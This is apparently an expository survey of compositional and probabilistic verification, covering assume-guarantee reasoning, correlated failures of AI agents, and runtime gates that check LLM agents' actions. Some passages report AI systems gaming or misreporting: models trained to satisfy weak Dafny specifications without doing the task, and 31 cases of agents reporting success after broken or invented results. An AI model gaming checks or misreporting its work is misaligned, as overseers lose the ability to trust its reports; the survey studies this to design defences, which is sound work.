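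In a mailing-list discussion of *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Derek Jones (2017) objected that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques at the same cost, which the study did not attempt. Heiser states that verifying seL4 took no more effort than traditional high-assurance engineering, which produces no proof, but this is a developer's estimate and not a controlled comparison. Costs are also changing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how an AI model proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

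## Guarantees that hold only with some probability

A verified kernel behaves as specified on every run in which its assumptions hold. Nobody can yet prove that much about a language model or an image-recognition network, so a contract for one usually guarantees success only with some probability. The strength of the combined guarantee for a series of such components depends on how their failures are related.

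### A thousand actions at 99.9 percent

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, and each meets its contract with probability 0.999. If the failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes the others neither more nor less likely, the probability that every action succeeds is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If we know nothing about how the failures are related, we can use the union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here the sum is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so the bound guarantees only that the probability of success is at least 0.

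No better guarantee follows from these figures alone. If exactly one randomly chosen action fails in each run, each action fails with probability 0.001, but no run succeeds. At the other extreme, all the actions fail together in one run in a thousand, and 99.9 percent of runs succeed.

Dependence between failures matters much less when failures are rare. If each of 1,000 actions succeeds with probability 0.99999, the union bound guarantees that the whole sequence succeeds with probability at least 0.99, and assuming independence raises that only to 0.99005.

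The figure of 0.37 also holds without independence, as long as each action succeeds with probability at least 0.999 after every possible history in which the earlier actions succeeded. A success rate averaged over many tests doesn't establish this, because the failures may be concentrated in situations that earlier actions create. The bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ for an imperfect world model needs a similar condition.

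### A program logic that adds up failures

Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *A program logic for union bounds*, build the union bound into Hoare logic. In notation close to Hoare's, their basic statement is

{P} S {Q} : β

It means that if S starts in any state that satisfies P, the probability that Q is false afterwards is at most β. P and Q are ordinary assertions about single states, so all the reasoning about probability is in the number β. The rule for sequences is:

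From {P} S {Q} : β₁ and {Q} T {R} : β₂, infer {P} S; T {R} : β₁ + β₂

If an agent misreads an invoice with probability at most 0.01 and pays a correctly read invoice wrongly with probability at most 0.002, the two steps together fail with probability at most 0.012. A loop that runs at most k times, with a failure probability of at most β each time, fails with probability at most k × β. An if-statement runs only one of its branches, so we don't add the branches' bounds together.

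The failure probability therefore behaves like the budgets that resource types track. Barthe and colleagues show that a proof in their logic can be turned into an ordinary Hoare proof about a program with one extra variable. This variable starts at 0 and grows at each random step by the failure probability permitted for that step.

One example is an algorithm that picks the best of several options without revealing too much about the private data behind the scores. It adds random noise to each score and chooses the option with the highest result. To keep the total failure probability below 0.05 with 100 options, the proof allows each score a 0.0005 probability of having noise larger than a set limit. That limit has to be about 2.5 times as high as it would be for a single option. If the noise in every score stays within the limit, the chosen option's true score is within twice that limit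 of the best.

The logic also covers calls to outside code that nobody can inspect, including an adversary who chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs. This works because β has to hold for every starting state that satisfies the precondition, however the program reached that state.

### Assumptions that hold with a given probability

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, attach probabilities to both parts of a contract for components that run in parallel. In simplified notation,

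⟨A, a⟩ M ⟨G, g⟩

means that whenever M is part of a system that satisfies A with probability at least a, the system satisfies G with probability at least g. A and G are safety properties. The simplest rule for two components is:

From ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨A, a⟩ and ⟨A, a⟩ M₂ ⟨G, g⟩, infer ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G, g⟩

In their example, M₁ is a controller that shuts down a device, M₂. The controller should send a warning before the shutdown signal, but omits it with probability 0.2. The device always shuts down correctly after a warning, and 90 percent of the time without one. Let A be "the warning comes before the shutdown signal" and G be "the device never fails":

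1. M₁ satisfies A with probability 0.8.
2. If A holds with probability at least 0.8, the device fails with probability at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.
3. The combined system therefore satisfies G with probability at least 0.98.

The final guarantee is stronger than the assumption because the device handles most missing warnings. Software can check the second premise by linear programming, without building a model of the whole system.

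The rule holds for every order in which the components might act, but it still assumes some independence. When two components take a step together, the model multiplies the probabilities of their random outcomes. A shared cause of failure has to appear explicitly in the model, or the calculation will omit it.

The probabilities may also be uncertain. In *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026) extend the rules to models whose probabilities depend on unknown parameters, such as the level of interference on a radio channel, and to models in which each probability can vary within a range during a run. They show that the rules do not carry over directly if, for example, an unknown probability has to keep the same value whenever the system returns to the same state.

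### Testing whether AI agents fail independently

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested the independence assumption on language models. Their framework has four conditions for agent A to hand work to agent B:

- B accepts the type of output that A produces.
- A's postcondition, together with an invariant about the handoff, implies B's precondition.
- A's policies allow nothing that B's policies prohibit.
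- If A breaks a rule and recovers, the resulting state still satisfies B's precondition.

These conditions are enough for contracts that always hold. If A and B meet their contracts only with probabilities p_A and p_B, the framework needs a fifth condition before it can multiply those probabilities. Given a correct handoff, B's chance of meeting its contract must not depend on whether A met its own. The pair then succeeds with probability at least p_A × p_B × p_h, where p_h is the probability of a correct handoff. An earlier paper stated the fifth condition without testing it.

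The main experiment had 18,000 missions, all retail or financial tasks such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code scored the results, so no AI judge could introduce errors of its own. Bhardwaj and colleagues registered their hypotheses and sample sizes in advance. The first agent always ran the model mistral-small-24b, and the second ran one of three models, with 6,000 missions for each:

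| Second agent's model | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both failed, as a share of missions where either did | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-small-24b (same model) | 39.4% | 37.2% | 90.0% | 784 |
| ministral-8b (same vendor) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 73.6% | 131 |
| gemma-3-12b-it (different vendor) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 79.4% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the second agent's odds of failing when the first has failed, divided by its odds of failing when the first has succeeded. It would be 1 if the failures were independent.

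Changing the model significantly reduced the association but left it very strong. Changing the vendor as well made no significant further difference to the odds ratio. The share of joint failures rose from 73.6 to 79.4 percent, but this is misleading because the smaller model, ministral-8b, often failed when the first agent had succeeded. Those failures lowered the 73.6 percent figure without making the two agents' failures more independent.

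In a handoff, the second agent can fail because it received bad work. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore ran smaller experiments in which the agents worked separately, and again found the strongest association between agents with the same model. In one experiment, two of the three agents always ran the same model while the third agent's model changed. The association between those two stayed about the same, so differences between the test runs probably don't explain the main result.

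The evidence about vendors is weak. The study used only one alternative model from the same vendor and one from another, and in one of the smaller experiments the odds ratio did fall when the vendor changed. The replacement models also differed in ability, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of different weaknesses from that of overall ability. Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose that they chose the odds ratio as their main measure after seeing the data. The measure they had registered was also significantly lower with a different vendor's model than with the same model.

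### When shared failures help and when they hurt

Failures that tend to occur together help a chain in which every agent must succeed, because they leave more runs with no failure at all. They hurt a design in which one agent is meant to make up for another's failure. The 6,000 missions with two copies of the same model illustrate both effects:

| Requirement | Probability if failures were independent | Measured |
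|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | 38.1% | 59.7% |
| At least one agent succeeds | 85.4% | 63.7% |

Multiplying the success rates of two such agents in a chain underestimates how often the chain succeeds, which is safe. When one agent is a backup for the other, multiplying the failure rates predicts that both fail in 14.6 percent of missions, but both failed in 36.3 percent.

The second case matters for an AI gate that reviews another AI's actions. If both run the same model, the gate may miss the mistakes the agent is most likely to make. The experiment is only indirect evidence of this, because the second agent was doing its own task rather than looking for the first agent's errors, and spotting a mistake may be easier or harder than avoiding it.

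### A certificate without an independence assumption

If we know only each agent's success rate, the union bound is often useless for a chain of agents. For four agents that each succeed 75 percent of the time, the failure rates add up to 100 percent, so the bound guarantees nothing. Bhardwaj and colleagues improve on it by also measuring how often groups of agents succeed on the same mission.

For four agents, there are 16 possible patterns of success and failure. The method treats the probability of each pattern as an unknown and then:

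1. measures how often each agent succeeds and how often each pair succeeds together, which gives ten figures
2. puts a confidence interval around each figure
3. uses linear programming to find the lowest probability of all four succeeding that is consistent with every interval.

The intervals are wide enough to contain the true values with 95 percent confidence. If they do, the true set of probabilities is one of the candidates, so the minimum cannot be too high.

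On 717 missions with four agents running the same model, the guaranteed success rate was 24.55 percent. Including the figures for the four groups of three agents raised it to 41.16 percent. All four agents succeeded in 53 percent of the missions. The complete system had run on every mission here, and in such cases counting its successes gives a tighter bound. The method is useful when engineers have tested only parts of the system together.

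Fitting a standard statistical model of how failures are related can give invalid bounds, even when the model matches every individual and pairwise success rate. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated a system for which this happened. The fitted model's lower bound, meant to be valid 95 percent of the time, was valid in 36 percent of trials with 250 missions and in 1 percent with 2,000, because more data made the bound more precise without correcting the model's error. The linear-programming bound was valid in every trial.

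The method cannot handle a chain of 1,000 actions directly, because the number of patterns doubles with each agent. Each certificate applies only to the kinds of missions, model versions and arrangement of agents it was issued for, so upgrading a model invalidates it.

The calculation also requires the team to fix the number of missions in advance. A team that watches the results and stops when they look good will issue too many false certificates. For this case, Bhardwaj and colleagues use a betting test. The test starts with a notional stake of 1 and, on each mission, bets that the system's chance of success is above the required rate. The team can issue a certificate when the stake reaches 20. If the chance of success on each mission, given everything that has happened before it, is never above the required rate, the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20.

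### Contracts for neural perception

A network that interprets camera images raises a further difficulty, because nobody can specify mathematically what every image of a runway, for example, looks like. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by defining the contract in terms of the network's outputs. The case study is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an airplane's position and heading on a taxiway. The airplane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

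They analyse the controller and the airplane's movement without the network, and calculate which estimates would keep the airplane safe. For example, if the airplane is right of the centre line and pointing right, the network may report any of the following:

- in the centre and pointing right
- on the right and pointing straight ahead
- on the right and pointing right.

Two of these reports are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left. The contract therefore does not require the network to be perfectly accurate.

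Proving that the network meets this contract is infeasible, so Păsăreanu and colleagues propose a monitor that checks the network's outputs while the airplane moves and stops the system when a sequence of estimates could be unsafe. In their model, this ensures safety whatever the network does. But as the journey gets longer, the probability that the monitor has stopped the system approaches 1, more slowly if the network is more accurate. The small chance of an error at each step still accumulates, but it now reduces the system's availability rather than its safety.

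*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) instead calculates how likely the airplane is to leave the taxiway. It replaces the camera and network with a table of error rates measured on 11,108 images. For instance, when the airplane points straight ahead, the network identifies its heading correctly 67.5 percent of the time. A model checker combines the table with models of the controller and the airplane.

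An added check rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. About 82 percent of the images pass, and accuracy on heading rises from 70 to 76 percent on those. The system takes another image after each rejection and gives up after a set number of rejections in a row.

This calculation treats each image as an independent random draw. With a limit of ten, the chance of ten rejections in a row is about one in 30 million. But glare or a dirty lens can spoil ten images in succession, so the real chance could be far higher. Repeated errors in the same direction are also more dangerous than scattered ones, because the controller gets no correct estimate to help it recover.

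### Rates that hold only for the tested conditions

The main objection to such contracts is that error rates measured in tests may not hold in use, which was also a problem for the pedestrian detector. The closed-loop study explicitly assumes that the distribution of images never changes and that the test images represent it. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculate confidence intervals for their results, but these account only for the limited number of images. A million pictures taken in sunshine would give very narrow intervals but little information about error rates in snow.

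*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) partly answers the objection with a separate table of error rates for each environmental condition. An engineer can then see which conditions are safe, but must still think of each condition and collect images of it. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a step that tests the calculated guarantee against data from the setting where the system will operate. This can expose a mismatch before deployment, but the conditions can still change afterwards.

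The objection is stronger when someone is trying to make the system fail, because an attacker can search for inputs that defeat a component and use them every time. An average error rate then gives no protection. Barthe and colleagues' rules still apply, because their bound covers every permitted input, but nobody knows how to prove a useful bound of that kind for a large neural network.

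## Finding assumptions and contracts automatically

In the TaxiNet study, software worked out what the controller needed from the neural network. For decades, engineers had to write such assumptions by hand, and the labour kept compositional proof from being widely used. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, tried assume-guarantee reasoning on large verification problems and found that success depended critically on constructing suitable "abstraction modules", simplified stand-ins for other parts of the system.

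Like a rely condition, an assumption has to be strong enough for one component's proof and weak enough for the rest of the system to satisfy.

### Learning an assumption from counterexamples

Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, automated the search for components with finitely many states and for safety properties. To prove that M₁ ∥ M₂ satisfies P, they use the basic rule for joining two components, which needs an assumption A that is enough for M₁ and that M₂ satisfies unconditionally. The software looks for A as follows:

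1. Guess an assumption A.
2. Check whether M₁ satisfies P in environments that satisfy A. If not, A is too weak. The model checker returns a counterexample, a trace that A allows and on which M₁ violates P. Use it to correct A, and repeat this step.
3. Check whether M₂ satisfies A. If so, the proof is complete.
4. If not, the model checker returns a trace of M₂ that A forbids. Run M₁ on that trace. If M₁ violates P, report a real fault. Otherwise A is too strong, so correct it to allow the trace and go back to step 2.

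The guesses come from L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning finite automata. L* queries whether particular sequences of actions belong to the behaviour it is learning, and builds the smallest automaton that fits the answers. Here it is learning the weakest assumption under which M₁ satisfies P, so a model checker can answer each query by running M₁ on the sequence.

In Cobleigh and colleagues' example, the component Input accepts an item ("input"), passes it on ("send") and waits for an acknowledgement ("ack"). The component Output receives the item, delivers it ("output") and returns the acknowledgement. The property P requires inputs and outputs to alternate, starting with an input.

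L* first guesses that sends and acks can come in any order and that outputs never happen. This fails step 2 with the trace input, send, ack, input, which has two inputs and no output between them. The next guess has two states:

| State | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| 0 | ack → 0, or send → 1 |
| 1 | output → 0, or send → 0 |

Input can no longer receive an ack immediately after its send, so it satisfies P. Output also satisfies the assumption, which completes the proof.

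Suppose a different Output can accept several sends before it delivers anything. Its trace send, send, output violates the assumption, because two sends lead back to state 0, which forbids an output. But Input never sends twice without an ack in between, so this trace cannot make Input violate P. The assumption is therefore too strong, and L* takes two more guesses to find an assumption that passes both checks.

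The search always ends. Each guess has more states than the one before, so if the weakest assumption has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong guesses. Once L* reaches the weakest assumption, M₁ passes by definition, and any trace of M₂ that the assumption forbids is a real fault. If the computer runs out of memory earlier, the latest guess still gives developers some idea of what M₁ needs.

Cobleigh and colleagues tried the method on a design model of software for K9, an experimental NASA Mars rover. One component executes plans and another monitors conditions. After the executor reads a certain shared variable, the monitor must not read it until the executor has cleared it. The method found a real violation on its fourth guess. No check explored more than 464 states, but the search took 8.6 seconds. Checking the whole system explored 3,630 states and took 0.5 seconds.

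### Whether splitting a system saves work

By 2008, Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues could write in *Learning to divide and conquer* that developing assumptions "used to be" difficult and manual. Automation also made it possible to test whether assume-guarantee reasoning was worth using. In *Breaking up is hard to do*, published the same year, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke tried every way of dividing each of a set of example systems into two parts. They used two verification tools and enlarged the systems by repeating some of their tasks.

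Assume-guarantee reasoning could handle larger systems than a check of the whole system in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. A better way of splitting the system into two parts could not have changed this, because the study covered every such split.

Later methods find assumptions and divide the system in different ways. In *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*, Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou don't learn the assumption. They use a simplified version of one component and refine it when it is too coarse. This version allows everything the component can do, so the component satisfies it automatically. The only remaining check is whether the other component satisfies the required property under that assumption.

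In *Recomposition*, Dardik, Porter and Kang (2024) divide a system into many small components, regroup them, and try several promising groupings in parallel. Their example is two-phase commit, in which a manager asks several databases whether they are ready and then tells them all either to commit a transaction or to abort it. With ten databases, the model checker TLC had not finished after an hour and 48 million states. Dividing the system into four components allowed the check to finish in 92 seconds with at most 261,002 states, even before any regrouping. Over a wider set of protocols, however, they describe their tool only as competitive with TLC, so the benefit depends on the system.

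Checking components separately can also find faults that a check of the whole system would miss. Blundell, Giannakopoulou and Pasareanu found a component of a NASA system that departed from its design without violating the property they were checking. The whole system would have passed the check, but the difference could matter once someone replaces a neighbouring component.

### Invariants for one component at a time

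TLC can check two-phase commit for a fixed number of databases, such as nine, but not for every number. Verifying it for every number requires an invariant, and invariants for large protocols get complicated because every component's steps must preserve them.

*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Dardik and Kang, 2025) divides the search for an inductive invariant among a system's components. Each component gets a contract, and existing search tools find a local invariant, which only that component's steps need to preserve. Together, the local invariants form an invariant of the whole system.

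For a simplified two-phase commit, the safety property is that no database commits if another aborts. In one workable contract, the manager guarantees that it orders a commit only after every database has reported ready, and that it never orders both a commit and an abort. The manager's own records are enough to prove this, and the proof for the databases can then assume it. A database can abort on its own only before it reports ready, so when the manager orders a commit, no database has aborted or can abort later.

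Dardik and Kang also found an invariant for an industrial protocol, used at the database company MongoDB, that existing automatic tools could not handle. Their method was only semi-automatic in this case, and two case studies are limited evidence of how well it works in general.

### Contracts written by language models

Language models can also propose contracts from the program text. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, tested this with DafnyCOMP, a benchmark of 300 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each program has two to five functions in a chain, where the output of one is the input of the next. The researchers removed the functions' contracts and asked 13 models to restore them.

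Xu, Li and colleagues report that 95.67 percent of the outputs were syntactically correct but only 3.69 percent passed the verifier, compared with more than 58 percent on earlier benchmarks of single functions. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 7 percent of the programs in eight attempts. The 3.69 percent figure looks too high, because the paper's results for the 13 models average about 1.3 percent after eight attempts. The final version (2026) adds 100 programs with more varied structures and reports a lower best result on chains, 2 percent.

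The most common failure, found in 39 percent of the 900 cases analysed, was a mismatch between a function's contract and the contracts of adjacent functions. In one program, a function called digitSum correctly adds up the digits of a number, but the model left out the postcondition "result ≥ 0". The next function requires a non-negative input. Both functions are correct, but the verifier rejects the program because digitSum's contract does not guarantee that its result is non-negative. The two payment certificates had the same gap when the account opened with 150.

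In 22 percent of cases, the code and its contract or proof contradicted each other. For example, one model generated the assertion 0 ≥ 1. In another 14 percent, the model failed to maintain an argument that had to hold across many steps, such as a loop invariant.

The first version of the paper attributed the failures to the models' architecture, but judging by how Xu and colleagues built the benchmark, feedback from the verifier seems to make a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4 translated programs into Dafny piece by piece and revised them up to ten times using the verifier's error messages. It produced a verified program, contracts included, in 564 of 1,200 cases (47 percent). When the same model had eight separate attempts to restore the contracts, it succeeded on 3.33 percent of the programs. The two tasks differ, however, and the benchmark includes only programs that the model had managed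 to verify.

### Proofs when people supply the specifications

Newer agents use feedback from failed proof attempts. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) built a system called Aria (unrelated to the British agency ARIA). They removed the proofs from the four core modules of Iris, a separation logic for concurrent programs, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write new ones. After each failed attempt, Aria gave the model the failed step and the goal still to be proved.

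Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in about 380 hours of model time, 79 percent of them on the first attempt. It also proved all 217 lemmas in a verification of Rust's standard libraries, and all 318 in a library where earlier language-model provers had proved only about one in eight.

The original Iris proofs are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues blocked access to the internet and the files' history, and report that all but the trivial proofs differ from the originals. Aria also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, though their counterparts had been proved in Coq. The Lean version divides the same mathematics into smaller lemmas, and Aria's first attempt succeeded on 90 percent of them, compared with 76 percent in Coq.

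But people had already chosen the lemmas. Their statements contain the invariants and intermediate facts needed to combine the proofs, so Aria had much less to invent than the models in DafnyCOMP.

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, leave more of this work to the agent. Their benchmark has 43 software repositories with 2,705 specifications. The agent has 90 minutes to write the code and prove in Lean that it meets every specification. The specifications are fixed, but the agent must find any lemmas it needs. In a second mode, the code is also fixed:

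| Model | Repositories completed, code and proofs | Repositories completed, proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | 27 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

The best agent proved 87.3 percent of the individual specifications when it also wrote the code. A repository has 63 specifications on average, so if failures were independent, the agent would have completed almost no repositories. It completed 27 of the 43 because its failures were clustered. The unproved specifications in a repository typically depended on the same few invariants, which the agent had not found.

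Ye and colleagues found the opposite pattern in completed repositories. In 80 of the 82 solutions, at least two specifications shared a lemma that the agent had written. Agents that could choose the code sometimes changed the program to make the proof easier. In five cases, they replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one and proved all 250 specifications, up from 201 with the original algorithms.

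The time limit probably held back the weaker agents, which were still writing proofs when it expired. Vero also has few concurrent protocols, so it gives little information about how well agents find rely conditions.

### Contracts that are proved but useless

A verifier checks a program only against the contract someone wrote for it, and that contract may be vacuous. For example, the triple {P} S {true} holds for every program S, so proving it establishes nothing about the result that a neighbouring component could rely on.

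Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much a verifier's approval meant for code generated by one method. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote Dafny programs for a standard set of programming tasks, and the verifier accepted 99.1 percent of them. Of the accepted programs, 94.7 percent had no postcondition, and only 1.9 percent had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification.

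The prompt probably contributed, because its example also lacked a postcondition. Vempaty and colleagues caution that a contract with a missing reference is not necessarily vacuous, since a programmer can write a useful condition directly in the postcondition. But if a function has no postcondition, another function's proof cannot assume anything about its result.

A contract can also refer to a specification that is too weak. In one example, a function should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only a result of at least 0, so a function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it.

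Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every contract to refer to a specification, but 11 percent of its fully verified programs on one benchmark and 15 percent on another still failed hidden tests. Some of these failures may come from faulty translation or incorrect tests. A further check on the second benchmark tested whether the postconditions rejected wrong answers and compared the preconditions with the intended ones. Of the 1,316 programs that had passed both the verifier and the hidden tests, only 41 percent also passed this check.

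Training can teach a model to exploit weak specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded models for writing Dafny programs that the verifier accepted. The score rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent, but some programs satisfied the specification without doing the intended task. After Tan removed tasks with weak specifications and let models revise their answers, training raised the pass rate from 9.7 to 31.1 percent.

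A specification can also be impossible to meet. Vero lets agents submit a proof that no program satisfies a given specification, or that several specifications contradict each other. These proofs exposed errors that human reviewers had missed, but they cannot identify a specification that is too weak.

The learning method of Cobleigh and colleagues avoids useless assumptions because it tests each guess against both components. An assumption that is too weak fails the check on M₁, which relies on it. Verified clients can test contracts from a language model in a similar way, and DeepSpec's goal was for every specification to have such clients. The missing "result ≥ 0" in digitSum was found this way. The last function in a chain has no such client, so people still have to check its contract by reading it.

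## What the certificate of one AI action must contain

Each action an agent takes starts from the state the previous action left, so it relies on what that action guaranteed. But when a gate certifies an action, the agent may not have chosen the next one yet. The certificate therefore has to support a proof about a sequence of actions that nobody knows in advance.

### A composition theorem for certified actions

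Suppose a gate keeps a record of relevant facts, such as a ledger of payments, and aims to keep an invariant I true of that record. The certificate for action aᵢ contains:

- a precondition Pᵢ, which implies I, and a postcondition Qᵢ
- a rely condition R, which limits what anyone else may do
- a proof that if aᵢ starts when Pᵢ is true and others keep to R, then I stays true while aᵢ runs and Qᵢ is true if it finishes.

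The actions run one at a time. If P₁ is true at the start, the world stays safe until the last action ends, provided that:

1. **Handover:** Qᵢ and the gate's record together imply Pᵢ₊₁.
2. **Freshness:** Pᵢ₊₁ then stays true until aᵢ₊₁ starts.
3. **Limits on others:** everyone else keeps to R.
4. **Coverage:** the agent can cause relevant effects only through the gate, and each proof covers everything its action can really do.
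5. **Correspondence:** whenever I is true of the record, the safety rule is true in the world.

We show by induction that Pᵢ is true when aᵢ starts, and that I has been true at every moment up to then. For i = 1, this is the starting condition. Suppose it is true for i. By premises 3 and 4, the proof in the certificate covers whatever happens while aᵢ runs, so I stays true and Qᵢ is true at the end. Premise 1 then gives Pᵢ₊₁, and premise 2 keeps it true until aᵢ₊₁ starts. Because Pᵢ₊₁ implies I, the invariant also holds during the wait. If an action never finishes, no later action starts, and I stays true. So I is true throughout, and by premise 5 the world is safe throughout.

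The theorem combines Hoare's rule of composition with Jones's rely conditions and adds a link to the world. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proves a similar theorem for one agent and gives a formal version in the proof assistant Lean. In its design, the agent supplies a proof with each tool call, and the gate writes the statement that the proof must establish.

The gate can check the handover when the agent proposes aᵢ₊₁, so the agent can choose each action as it goes. The theorem does not cover leaks that appear only when we compare runs. If certificates hold only with some probability, the sum of their failure bounds limits the probability that any of them fails.

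### What any gate can secure

A gate must be able to enforce the invariant. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers gates that never block or alter a compliant action and that receive correct answers to any factual question a rule depends on. Such a gate can enforce a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can determine from the history so far whether the next action would violate it. A daily cap on transfers to each recipient qualifies, because the gate can keep a running total for each recipient.

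No gate of this kind can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". Once a payment has gone out, the gate cannot take it back or make the agent confirm it. Blocking the payment beforehand would also stop an agent that was going to confirm it.

Some rules depend on a judgement that can be wrong, such as whether an email contains personal data. For a single decision, Ray shows that the information available to the gate determines the best possible trade-off between missed violations and wrongly blocked actions. Adding software that uses the same information cannot improve on it. The trade-off is harder to measure over a whole run because an agent may behave differently after a block, so recordings of agents without a gate may not show how well the gate would work.

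A gate may also block compliant actions because its rule is cruder than the requirement. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a budget of 2,000 euros for three hotel nights. A limit of 600 per night keeps spending within the budget, but it rejects one night at 900 followed by two at 500, which total 1,900. Their gate would accept the 900-euro booking with a proof that it keeps total commitments within 2,000. However, a safe action does not run if the agent cannot find a proof in time.

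### Handover through a temporal contract

When an agent improvises, nobody has a chance to write the intermediate assertions by hand. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that computes them automatically. It uses assume-guarantee contracts about sequences of tool calls, written in a temporal logic for finite traces. A contract might require that no refund happens before an approval and that no refund exceeds $42.

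ContrAgent translates each assumption and each guarantee into a finite automaton that updates its state with every action. That state, together with some counters, serves as the intermediate assertion. In the refund example, it records whether an approval has happened. If the agent proposes a $50 refund without an approval, the gate blocks it before the tool runs and returns the reason to the agent.

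Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark in which agents must follow the written procedures of seven kinds of service, such as a bank and a library. They used 40 tasks for each, with Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Permitted tasks completed | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 32% | 91% | |
| Procedure in the prompt | 94% | 64% | 0.905 s |
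| Second model judges each call | 98% | 24% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 98% | 90% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, the prompt's safety score fell to 45 percent while ContrAgent's stayed at 98, as we should expect when the gate's verdict does not depend on the agent's model. But the weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks, 68 percent instead of 90.

The same contracts did less well in a second test, detecting about 75 percent of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs by other models. Xiao and colleagues attribute nearly all the misses to requirements that the contracts do not cover. Correcting the most influential reading of the traces would have raised detection by only 0.3 percentage points.

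ContrAgent also checks whether all the contracts in its library can be satisfied together and reports the smallest sets that conflict. It does not yet compose contracts across several agents.

To enforce an obligation that follows an action, ContrAgent can require a particular tool call as the next action and reject everything else. This turns a requirement to act eventually into a safety property. The agent can still end the session without making the call, which Xiao and colleagues count as a violation of the contract.

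A handover is also only as reliable as the evidence for Qᵢ. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hard evidence, which a program can check without trusting the model, from soft evidence, such as the model's statement that it has finished. Rerunning the test suite, for example, gives hard evidence that a software patch passes its tests. The paper presents 31 undisputed cases in which an AI system reported success after a broken, incomplete or invented result. Of 12 public agent systems and test harnesses, only two had a documented gate that required hard evidence before accepting finished work. A certificate should therefore name the evidence the gate will rely on when it records the postcondition.

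### When one check makes another out of date

A precondition can become false between the check and the action even if no outsider interferes, because the gate's own checks may alter the action. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) studies an agent that orders stock under three checks. The first verifies that the agent has authority for an order of this value, the second that the order fits the budget, and the third that the data behind it are valid. If the third check finds an outdated unit price, it substitutes a trusted one. This changes the order's value, so the order that the first two checks approved will never run.

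In one of Besanson's examples, an order worth 31.06 is within the agent's limit of 35.54, but correcting the price raises its value to 40.02. If all the checks run once, on the original order, the corrected order goes through even though it exceeds the limit.

Besanson's protocol makes the correction first, recalculates every value that depends on it, runs all the checks again on the final order, and applies the strictest verdict. In a simulation designed to expose the problem, checking once let through 239 violations among 10,164 orders. With the protocol, no executed order violated a check in any of 30 runs. The simulation used real retail data with artificial defects, so these figures do not measure how common the problem is in practice.

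The order of corrections matters when more than one check can make them. Suppose the budget check can reduce an order's quantity, and an agent with a budget of 100 orders ten units at a recorded price of 8. The correct price is 20:

- If the price correction comes first, the order costs 200, and the budget check reduces it to five units for 100.
- If the budget check comes first, it sees a cost of 80 and changes nothing. The price correction then raises the cost to 200.

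Besanson compared the two sequences of correction at 243 combinations of quantity, prices and budgets, and they gave different results at 86. Running every check again would catch the overspend in the second case, but the gate would then reject an order that it could have reduced. Besanson therefore fixes the sequence in advance, with the data check first, and treats it as part of the policy.

Ng and colleagues give a simpler way to combine monitors, but it requires each monitor to observe different events. Besanson's three checks do not meet that condition because they all depend on the price.

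Besanson's theorem assumes that nothing relevant changes between the last check and the action. Ciliberto and colleagues relax this assumption for changes while the agent prepares its proof. Their gate publishes numbered views of the state and regularly runs a control step, which may wait, correct something or end the contract. The agent names the view it used and a number n, and must prove that its action is safe in every state that up to n control steps could produce from that view. The gate refuses the request if, since that view, more than n control steps have passed or another tool call has run. A larger n gives the agent more time to prepare its proof, but the proof has to allow for more change.

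### Limits on outsiders and ungated effects

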